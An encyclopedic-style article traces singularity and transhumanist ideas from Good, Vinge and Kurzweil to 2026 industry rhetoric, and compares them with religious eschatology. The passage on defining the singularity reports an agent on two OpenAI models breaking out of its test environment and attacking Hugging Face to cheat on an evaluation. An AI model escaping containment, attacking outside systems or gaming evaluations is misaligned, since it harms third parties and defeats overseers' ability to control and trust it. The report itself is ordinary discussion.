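# Critiques of singularity and transhumanist accounts of artificial intelligence

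## What singularity and transhumanist accounts of AI claim

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Most versions involve superintelligence, a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all areas of thought. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence.

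Belief in a singularity and transhumanism do not require each other. A person can expect superintelligent machines and dread them, or want a much longer life and have no opinion about computers. But from the 1980s onward, the same writers often defended both ideas, and some of their best-known books describe a future in which machines become more intelligent than humans and people then use those machines to leave their biology behind. By 2026, the heads of several AI companies were describing their own work in these terms.

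### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at zero. Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but judged that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, not of minds greater than human.

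Superhuman machine minds entered these accounts with the British statistician Irving John Good, a wartime codebreaker and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He believed designers would first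 have to understand human thought better, so he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons hold meaning and memory.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tied the idea to trends in computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and that self-improving machines would follow and spread into space. He hoped that people could then live on by copying the pattern of their brains into computers, which later writers call uploading. Ten years later, he moved his dates to 2040 for human-level AI and 2050 for intelligence far beyond it.

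Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, popularised the term "singularity". In a 1983 magazine piece he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. His 1993 essay, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could happen: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might become so close that their users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely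 on computer hardware, and he based his dates mainly on its steady improvement.

Vinge used evolution to illustrate how large the change would be. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can simulate the results in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open an era as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and developments once expected in a million years might arrive within a century. Vinge thought no one could prevent this, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that outlawed the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He called the physical extinction of humanity one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening,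 and said he would rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), without Vinge's pessimism. Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that whenever one technology runs into a barrier, engineers find another that gets past it. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. From it he derived two dates, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, gives as 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for when humans and computers essentially merge. According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, Kurzweil added the merger to Vinge's idea, with nanotechnology and brain–computer interfaces letting people transcend the limits of their bodies and brains.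 In Kurzweil's account, no distinction between human and machine remains after the singularity. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

### Transhumanism

The hope of getting beyond the body is older than these forecasts. Julian Huxley, a British biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Huxley wrote that most human lives so far had been short and wretched, but that people had good grounds to believe they could largely overcome the limits responsible. He thought the species could, "if it wishes, transcend itself" as a whole, which only scattered individuals had done until then. He expected people to do this through reason, science and technology in general, and to remain human.

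Later transhumanists gave up that last expectation. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, taught in New York from the 1960s that people who took up new technologies and ways of life were "transhuman", on their way to becoming something else. In 1990 the philosopher Max More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition, in which their capacities would exceed those of present-day humans. More kept much of ordinary humanism, including its respect for reason and its attachment to this life instead of a next one, but added the expectation that science would radically alter human life. In 1992 he and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list introduced many people to these views.

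The transhumanist movement took its present shape in 1998, when the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. Its members adopted a two-part definition of transhumanism. The first part affirms that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, above all by developing technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and by making those technologies widely available. The second part includes the study of the dangers of those technologies, which Bostrom has written about at length. His 2002 paper on the ways humanity might die out describes a superintelligent machine whose makers tell it to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Some of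 the best-known warnings about AI thus come from transhumanists.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, complained in 2007 that people were using the word "singularity" for three ideas that do not fit together.

For Kurzweil, the singularity is accelerating change. Progress follows a steepening curve, regular enough that a forecaster can extend it to predict dates. For Vinge, it is the point past which prediction fails because minds greater than human are making the decisions. For Good, it is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI. Yudkowsky objected that Kurzweil extends his trend lines unchanged past the arrival of self-improving machines. Vinge's account rules out forecasting beyond that point, and Good's implies that progress should speed up sharply there.

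How well people could predict events after the singularity depends on the kind of mind that emerges. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed would probably produce no human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Most speculation dealt with weak superhumanity, but Vinge thought strong superhumanity was a better guide to what would follow. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* accepted that such minds might be to people as people are to ants, but held that ants could still predict some of what people do.

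### The four claims

Singularity and transhumanist accounts make as many as four claims about AI, which need separate names because an objection to one may not apply to the others.

These accounts claim that superintelligence is near, which in practice means years or a few decades away. Vinge and Kurzweil inferred this from improvements in computer hardware. More recent defenders of the claim point to what AI systems have already done. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, cites systems that have supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems and designed viruses from scratch in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*.

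The self-improvement claim, classically stated by Good, is that AI will drive its own rapid progress. In its full form, which engineers call recursive self-improvement, a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached this point and that it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

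The transformation claim is that people can merge with machines or become machines, through implants and interfaces or through uploading. Vinge thought this might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI from nothing, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in the human brain. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, see merging with computers more defensively, as the only hope of controlling superintelligent ones.

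These accounts also claim that all this would be good. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good asserts that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Clark describes more everyday benefits. After half a century in which countries employed more and more researchers and got less from each, faster science would make people healthier and give them more time with those they love.

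Kurzweil holds all four claims, and critics often write as if everyone did. But a person can hold any one of them without holding the other three.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a claim that is almost entirely about timing. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) reprints a post in which he writes that the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. His test is whether he would have seen the past few weeks' news as the beginning of a singularity if he had read it twenty years ago, and he says he would have. The test doesn't involve a feedback loop or uploading, and he speaks of terrors as well as wonders.

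The philosopher David Chalmers defends the self-improvement claim without the near date. In 2010 he argued for a version of Good's argument while allowing centuries for the machines to arrive, and he treated uploading and whether the outcome would be good as separate questions. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the transformation claim on its own. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads, copies of scanned human brains, which might come into being before any superintelligent AI. The scenario does not depend on a machine that redesigns itself, and Hanson offers it as a forecast, not a recommendation. Huxley held only the value claim in 1957. He wanted humanity to transcend itself, but he wrote eight years before Good's paper and did not have in mind joining people to computers.

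The combination that matters most in current politics accepts the claims about timing and self-improvement but not the claim about value. Vinge leaned that way, as does Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Wang as warning that superintelligence is coming soon. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, and urges leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. Wang and Kurzweil could agree on much of the first two claims, but they would disagree about whether to look forward to the outcome.

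### The vocabulary in 2025 and 2026

For decades the singularity was a subject for novelists, futurists and a few philosophers. In January 2025 Altman posted online, "near the singularity; unclear which side." That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that life so far felt much less weird than it seemed it should. The essay combines three of the four claims: that superintelligence is close, that several feedback loops are driving it, and that people will find the change manageable because each new wonder soon becomes routine. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises the loops as AI that speeds up research, research that yields better AI and robots, and robots that build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz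 thanked Altman for publishing the essay but attacked its reassurance, arguing that by default things would not be fine.

In 2026 several technology leaders began to describe the singularity as present rather than future. Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Altman told a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and called it "hugely positive, awesome for the world". In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that the firm had been operating on that basis since. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing in its foothills. On 17 October Clark told economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is something of an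 exception, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he prefers the term "the AI exponential".

These people do not all mean the same thing by "singularity". The Collisons' evidence is commercial and fits the accelerating change meaning. Kahn reports that new incorporations through one Stripe product more than doubled, sign-ups rose by half in a year, and the typical new business was earning 50% more than its counterpart a year earlier. Clark means that AI is speeding up science as a whole until humans struggle to keep up, though he also quotes Vinge on the point where existing models fail. Kahn finds hints of Clark's version in the 722 mathematical papers OpenAI released in October, which an unreleased model produced on more than 370 open problems. Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution,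 which is Good's meaning, and adds that the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement.

Whether the singularity has arrived can depend on how it is defined. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk repeated that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it had not. He said a singularity would also require an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task humans had given them and OpenAI could shut them down. Altman's gradual version, in which the change begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal, requires neither condition.

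AI's capabilities are less open to interpretation. In late November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) places all of these releases within a single week. AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of engineers, according to Clark, and increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own. Axios reported that, as of August, humans still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

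The US government now uses "superintelligence" officially in a sense that has little to do with these accounts. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes. Trump considers the new term "much more accurate". Giella reports that the order gives it the definition US law already gave artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. This definition includes programs that recommend films. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

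An American official who writes "Super Intelligence" may therefore believe all four claims or none of them. Usage varies even within the federal government. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicts that from 2027 Congress will reserve "SI" for models that have reached or come close to superintelligence, which would restore a meaning close to the older one.

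## The comparison with religious beliefs about the end of the world

An eschatology is a teaching about judgement, salvation, the end of history and the world to come. Apocalypticism is a kind of eschatology which holds that the present corrupt world will soon give way to a perfected one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained early on of a "cybernetic eschatology" among his colleagues, but scholars of religion, above all Robert Geraci, have made the comparison in more detail. Geraci gave the name Apocalyptic AI to popular writing on AI that has the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism.

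Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three elements in both ancient Jewish and Christian texts and popular science books about robots: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. His 2010 book added a fourth, a view of the world as divided in two. The ancient texts include 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. The modern ones are mainly two books by Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Geraci holds that the modern authors borrowed the pattern directly from Judaism and Christianity, a stronger claim than saying that the texts are similar.

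### Geraci's four features

Ancient apocalyptic writers divided the world into opposed pairs, such as heaven and earth, angels and devils, saints and sinners. In 4 Ezra, an angel explains that God made two worlds. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, and Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add two parallel pairs, machine and biology, and software and hardware. Kurzweil treats the body as the hardware of the human computer, which will fail, and a person's "mind file" as software that need not. This is the loosest of the four matches, because the ancient division is between good and evil, and nobody considers the brain's limits evil.

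The second feature is alienation. The faithful suffer because evil appears to be winning, as the righteous complain in 1 Enoch: "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail." Moravec complains about human biology, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. He calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. The comparison can hold even though Moravec is a well-paid roboticist and not a member of a conquered people. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, points out that prosperous Jews under Greek and Roman rule felt alienated too, because foreign government put their covenant with God in question. He also stresses that apocalyptic believers were optimists who expected the crisis to end well and soon.

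Both the religious and the technological accounts end with a new world. Revelation describes a new heaven and a new earth after the first have passed away. Isaiah used similar words centuries earlier, but Geraci reads them as a metaphor that later apocalypses took literally. Kurzweil expects the "dumb" matter of the universe to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Moravec imagines a "Mind Fire" of computation that spreads through space and eventually swallows earthly life. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces it. Moravec expects robots to keep people in a "comfortable tribalism", rather like Eden, before biological life ends.

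In both accounts, people also need new bodies to live in the new world. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise imperishable. Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both he and Moravec expect future minds to bring back the dead as detailed simulations. They take a person to be a pattern, so they think a sufficiently detailed copy would be as good as the original. Kurzweil has told *Rolling Stone* how this might be done for his own father. The likeness is close, but Geraci himself notes a difference. Most ancient believers objected only to the sinful bodies people now have, and Paul promised a better body, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil expect people eventually to manage without a physical one.

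In ancient apocalyptic texts, God has already determined how history will end. Modern accounts of the singularity give that role to evolution, which they treat as equally certain to reach its outcome, first through living things and then through technology. Kurzweil openly acknowledges the resemblance. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, notes that Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion.

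Geraci allows that the pattern doesn't fit every author. Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy, who writes about robots and human relationships, leaves the question open. Of the four claims, Geraci's comparison applies most closely to transformation, and to the conviction that transformation would be good. The timing claim resembles the belief that the end is near. Self-improvement has no real counterpart, since no ancient apocalypse includes a saviour who designs a better one. The comparison therefore fits Kurzweil's account much better than Sam Altman's "gentle singularity".

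### Kurzweil and popular Christianity

Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, thought a comparison with living religion would be more revealing than one with ancient texts. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares Kurzweil with three best-selling American evangelicals: Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell.

Lindsey's account is the closest match. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, he interpreted Jesus's saying that "this generation" would not pass away before the end to mean about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948. The Rapture would come first, when Christ would lift all true believers into the air and give them glorious bodies that never age. Seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist would follow, then a thousand years of peace. Finally, Christ would loosen the atoms of the galaxy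 and put them back together as a new heaven and earth.

Kurzweil divides cosmic evolution into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward until it saturates the universe. He also mentions the futurist John Smart's suggestion that civilisations which have filled their own region of space create a new universe and leave for it, which reminds Cole-Turner of the Rapture. Cole-Turner finds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect the changes to come within a generation and in distinct stages that people can know beforehand.

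Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about who causes the changes. In Lindsey's account, people barely understand the events, and technology mostly makes things worse by giving the Antichrist nuclear weapons. In Kurzweil's account, human technology sets off the singularity. Cole-Turner adds that this contrast has limits, because in Kurzweil's story, too, a superhuman intelligence takes over from people after the singularity.

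The other two evangelicals, Warren and Bell, show how much Christians' views vary. Warren thinks it futile to speculate about dates. He describes each believer as "a work in progress". Nick Bostrom uses almost the same phrase for human nature, but Warren is referring to a person's character, and he warns his readers that they will never become gods. Bell says God is looking for human partners in renewing this world. Cole-Turner places Kurzweil nearer in mood to Warren and Bell than to Lindsey, because Kurzweil is confident that the universe is heading somewhere good.

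Cole-Turner suggests two explanations for the similarities without choosing between them. Centuries of Christianity may have left behind a culture of "perpetual discontent and expectation", or the technologists may be inventing a religion of their own, with a god who arrives only at the end.

### Transhumanism as a "secularist faith"

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, widened the comparison from books about robots to transhumanism in general. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), she argues that the movement restates religious hopes, such as immortality, in secular terms and gives technology the power to save that believers had reserved for God. She finds the strand that looks forward to uploading "saturated with religious themes", but calls the strand that wants better medicine, longer lives and sharper minds in the near future "straightforwardly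 secular".

Her essay adds history that is missing from Geraci's comparison of ancient and recent books. Julian Huxley published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927, thirty years before his essay on transhumanism, and he kept using words like "destiny" and "the sacred" for his hopes about evolution. In nineteenth-century Russia, Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's common task was to raise the dead by scientific means. He anticipated much of the transhumanist programme by a century, and the Russian Transhumanist Association later adopted his views.

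James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, published a history of the "techno-millennial imagination" in the same issue of the journal *Zygon*. Millenarianism is the expectation of a coming age of perfection, named after the thousand years in Revelation. Hughes's history starts in 1626, around the publication of Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a story about an island governed with the help of scientists. Tirosh-Samuelson considers Hughes more cautious than Geraci. Hughes describes how singularity beliefs have blended with religious millennialism, but he treats religious transhumanism as one strand of the movement among several and pays attention to its internal disputes. He also shows that eugenics, which Huxley supported for decades, was a utopian project to save humanity from its biology.

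Some transhumanists openly combine their ideas with religious belief. The Mormon Transhumanist Association was the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association, and its members see engineered immortality as part of the eternal progress that their church teaches. Lincoln Cannon, its best-known thinker, told Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, that he equates the resurrection of the dead with the singularity: "In my mind they're the same thing." Epstein reports the remark in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

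Tirosh-Samuelson is less reliable on what evangelicals believe. She writes that they, like transhumanists, expect technology to transform nature, and cites an article by Cole-Turner as her source. But in that article, Cole-Turner writes that Lindsey expects God to transform nature, and that Warren and Bell deny that technology can redeem anyone.

### From AI hopes to AI fears

Geraci and Cole-Turner wrote mainly about people who looked forward to the singularity. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, gave a reason to include people who dread it in the comparison. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary of her 2019 article, anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair in apocalyptic visions of AI. A person who feels that humanity's fate is about to be decided may expect rescue or disaster, and may move from one expectation to the other.

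After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, journalists and essayists brought the comparison to general readers. In 2023 Sigal Samuel wrote in *Vox* that Silicon Valley's vision of AI was religion repackaged. Epstein looked for actual religious organisations and found one, Way of the Future. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars, registered it as a church devoted to the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights charity. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting it and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him, a small number compared with the millions the industry employs.

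Epstein thinks a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk has been more influential. A user named Roko posted it on LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. It imagines a benevolent superintelligence that wants to have existed sooner, because it could then have helped more people. To give people in the past a reason to hurry, it punishes everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. Epstein calls this "AI hell", which is a fair description. But the episode is weak evidence of what people concerned with AI believe. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, and Epstein doesn't point to a community that lives by it. He concedes that many people who play with such scenarios may be joking.

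Shullenberger (2026) has better evidence in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an essay for the *Washington Post*. He compares Silicon Valley to the burned-over district, the part of New York State that saw repeated religious revivals in the early nineteenth century, and likens the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to the feuds of splinter sects. He argues that technology used to be about means, while the pursuit of superintelligence is about ends. As a teenager, Yudkowsky called that pursuit "the Interim Meaning of Life". He inspired many of the people now trying to build a superintelligence, then became the best-known opponent of building one. His career fits Singler's account well, because he went from expecting salvation to expecting doom while still believing that superintelligence would decide everything.

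Other critics link AI's pessimists and optimists more closely. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the philosopher Émile Torres calls the dispute between AI "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want development to go as fast as possible, a "clash of eschatologies" within one futuristic faith. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, sees AI doomsaying as faith in technology disguised as fear of it, since prophets of destruction also tend to promise salvation. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares superintelligence to Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival in Jewish tradition is the last crisis before the messiah redeems the world.

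These comparisons fit poorly with many of the warnings about AI, which contain no redemption. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has written a book on how people came to think about human extinction, argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends morality for good and leaves behind a physical universe with no tendency to bring human values back. Geraci similarly says that Hollywood films in which the world ends are eschatological, but not apocalyptic unless a better world follows. By his own standard, a forecast that AI will kill everyone is not Apocalyptic AI. Warnings from people who also expect a splendid future if AI turns out safe come much closer.

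Moynihan still finds religious inheritances on both sides. He compares the most extreme accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought that a person could embody God by casting off moral restraint. The safety side reminds him of late medieval arguments about omnipotence. Franciscans such as William of Ockham distinguished what God could do from what God has chosen to do, and the first frightened them. Researchers now worry similarly about the gap between everything a superintelligence could do and what an aligned one, whose goals fit human values, would do. Moynihan also thinks that some people who hope for aligned AI expect it to settle every question and end all disagreement, much as Christians once looked forward to a thousand years of unchanging happiness.

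### Inherited or independent

A sceptic can reply that any story of sudden, welcome change will resemble religious beliefs about the end of the world, because it needs a flawed present, a better future, and people fit to live in that future. If the likeness goes no further, the religious history is irrelevant.

One way to test this is to look at countries that have robots and AI but a different religious past, and Geraci uses Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks, people and manufactured things, so a robot can have a spirit without anything having to escape from its body. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature within them, although he also said that no one could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. Japanese authors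 thus connected robots with religion without expecting the end of the biological world. Geraci's later book, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the United States with India, where he found apocalyptic ideas about AI largely absent.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) examines whether people in all ages have expected technology to end the world. It finds that the closest parallel to this expectation before the modern era is the millenarian movements of Christian societies.

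The absence of Apocalyptic AI in India and Japan is decent evidence that computers alone do not produce the story, but much weaker evidence that Christianity does. Both countries differ from the United States in their industries, science fiction and research funding, as well as in religion. Something else characteristically American would explain the absence just as easily.

Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg, traces the law of accelerating returns to the Enlightenment in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (Krüger, 2021). Eighteenth-century French philosophers taught that progress follows a law, because each generation begins with the knowledge of the one before, and many of their contemporaries believed that progress was speeding up. Edward Gibbon described it as "infinitely slow in the beginning,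 and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity", a description that also fits Kurzweil's charts. Krüger argues that the prospect of acceleration gave supporters hope, then as now, of seeing the benefits in their own lifetimes.

The second source is the American frontier, the line between settled land and wilderness that became a metaphor for science after the land ran out. Vannevar Bush, who advised President Roosevelt on science, titled his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In Krüger's reading, the singularity is the last such frontier, which people cannot cross unaided but machines can. (Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci's analysis for omitting race and colonialism, which are part of this history.) The third source is the physics of black holes, from which Vinge took his image of the singularity.

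Krüger recognizes that none of these is fully separate from religion. Puritan settlers gave the frontier its missionary purpose. Krüger cites the German scholar Ernst Benz, who found the expectation that history is speeding up in Christian accounts of salvation and noted that Columbus believed the end of the world was close when he sailed. Joseph Priestley and other eighteenth-century British writers on progress saw it as God's plan for humanity. An American engineer could have absorbed the pattern from Enlightenment philosophy and Christianity at the same time, and might not be able to tell the two influences apart.

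The best-documented line of religious influence starts in the twentieth century with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. He taught that evolution was producing ever more complex forms of mind, which would converge on a divine "Omega Point". The physicist Frank Tipler identified the Omega Point with the final state of the universe, and expected computers to keep human minds alive until then. Krüger finds that Kurzweil adopted Tipler's idea of intelligence colonising the universe until God is realised. Much of the religious inheritance in Kurzweil's book therefore reached him through a modern theology of evolution, rather than through the direct borrowing that Geraci describes.

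Philosophers had already debated this about progress in general. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a secularized form of Christian eschatology, and so did not originate in modernity. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people formed the idea of progress from their own discoveries as these accumulated and the apocalypse repeatedly failed to occur. But he thought Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to where history as a whole is going. Once they no longer accepted the Christian answer, they stretched the idea of progress to provide one, a process Blumenberg called "reoccupation".

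Moynihan applies Blumenberg's account to AI, and it fits the evidence better than either direct borrowing or coincidence. People discovered that computers could become faster and that machines could help design their successors without relying on the Book of Revelation. The expectation that these machines will defeat death, wake up the universe and bring history to its proper conclusion goes well beyond those discoveries. Moynihan now thinks the end of his own book on extinction overreached in the same way when it considered whether mind is meant to triumph over nature.

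### Where the likeness fails

In the ancient apocalypses, an angel or a vision reveals to the author what God has hidden, and readers accept the account on that authority. Kurzweil instead supports his predictions with a series of graphs. He lists milestones that should come before the singularity, which Krüger compares to the signs of the end in Revelation, but he also marks his earlier predictions, though his marking may be generous. Readers with the right data can still check a trend in computer hardware, whereas they have no way to check what the angel told Ezra.

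Transhumanist accounts of immortality also differ from Jewish and Christian ones in having no judge. In Jewish and Christian tradition, salvation depends on God's judgment of how a person has lived, and the blessed and the damned are separated forever. Krüger finds that writers such as Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler offer immortality to every living human being, whatever they have done. The closest Christian parallel he finds is the American Universalists, whose creed of 1803 promised that God would restore the whole human family to holiness and happiness. Kurzweil grew up a Unitarian, but Krüger warns against reading much into this, because writers with other upbringings came to the same conclusion. Roko's Basilisk is the exception because it has a judge, a commandment and a punishment, but most of its first readers treated it as something to get rid of.

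Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, and whether singularity writers are vaguer about what happens afterwards depends on the author. Krüger says that neither Vinge nor Kurzweil precisely describes life after the singularity. This is true of Vinge, whose central idea was that we cannot see past it. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot likens this image to the medieval theologian Anselm's account of the light of God. But Kurzweil also spends many pages on nanobots, virtual bodies and the sixth epoch.

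Finally, a superintelligence will exist only if someone builds it, and most of those who warn about it think its safety depends on how it is built. In Lindsey's account, by contrast, an individual can accept or refuse Jesus, but nothing else people do affects the outcome. Kurzweil and Vinge are closer to the religious pattern, since both thought the singularity would happen regardless. Nor have all believers been as passive as Lindsey's. Fedorov thought that raising the dead was a job for scientists, and Bell's God wants people as partners. The difference therefore separates AI researchers more sharply from fundamentalists than from Christians in general.

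### What counts as religion

Scholars of religion do not share a definition of religion, so whether any of this makes transhumanism one depends on the definition used. A common approach is to list typical features of religions, such as supernatural beings, a distinction between sacred and profane, rituals, prayer, a moral code, and a community with a way of life. Transhumanism has a worldview and a community, but little prayer or ritual. Tirosh-Samuelson admits that it has not yet developed rituals, but expects that it eventually will.

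The alternative is to ask what a set of beliefs does for the people who hold it. On this basis she concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion, because it gives its adherents meaning, a story about where history is going, and something to recruit others to. Geraci goes further and calls it "a pervasive religious system". Amarnath Amarasingam has argued that futurology is a new religious movement, with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and a fairly complete vision of salvation. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins makes a weaker claim, that transhumanism could be "religious, if not a religion".

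Most transhumanists reject the label "religious". Bostrom presents the movement as an extension of secular humanism, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he avoided the word "singularity" partly because it had acquired an almost millenarian aura. The young Yudkowsky, who hoped to "save everyone, heal the planet", also insisted on a sharp distinction between the singularity and religion. A few transhumanists, like Gregory Jordan, would welcome the label. Jordan thinks transhumanism already serves some of the functions of a religion, and would serve them better if its members acknowledged this and kept it free of dogma.

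A drawback of the functional definition is that it can also cover secular political movements. Tirosh-Samuelson sees much in common between communism and Huxley's faith in evolution, and Moynihan observes that climate scientists and "woke" politics are also accused by their opponents of being secular religions. If every movement with a cause, a hoped-for future and devoted members qualifies, then calling transhumanism a religion does little to distinguish it from the others.

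## Objections to overcoming human limits

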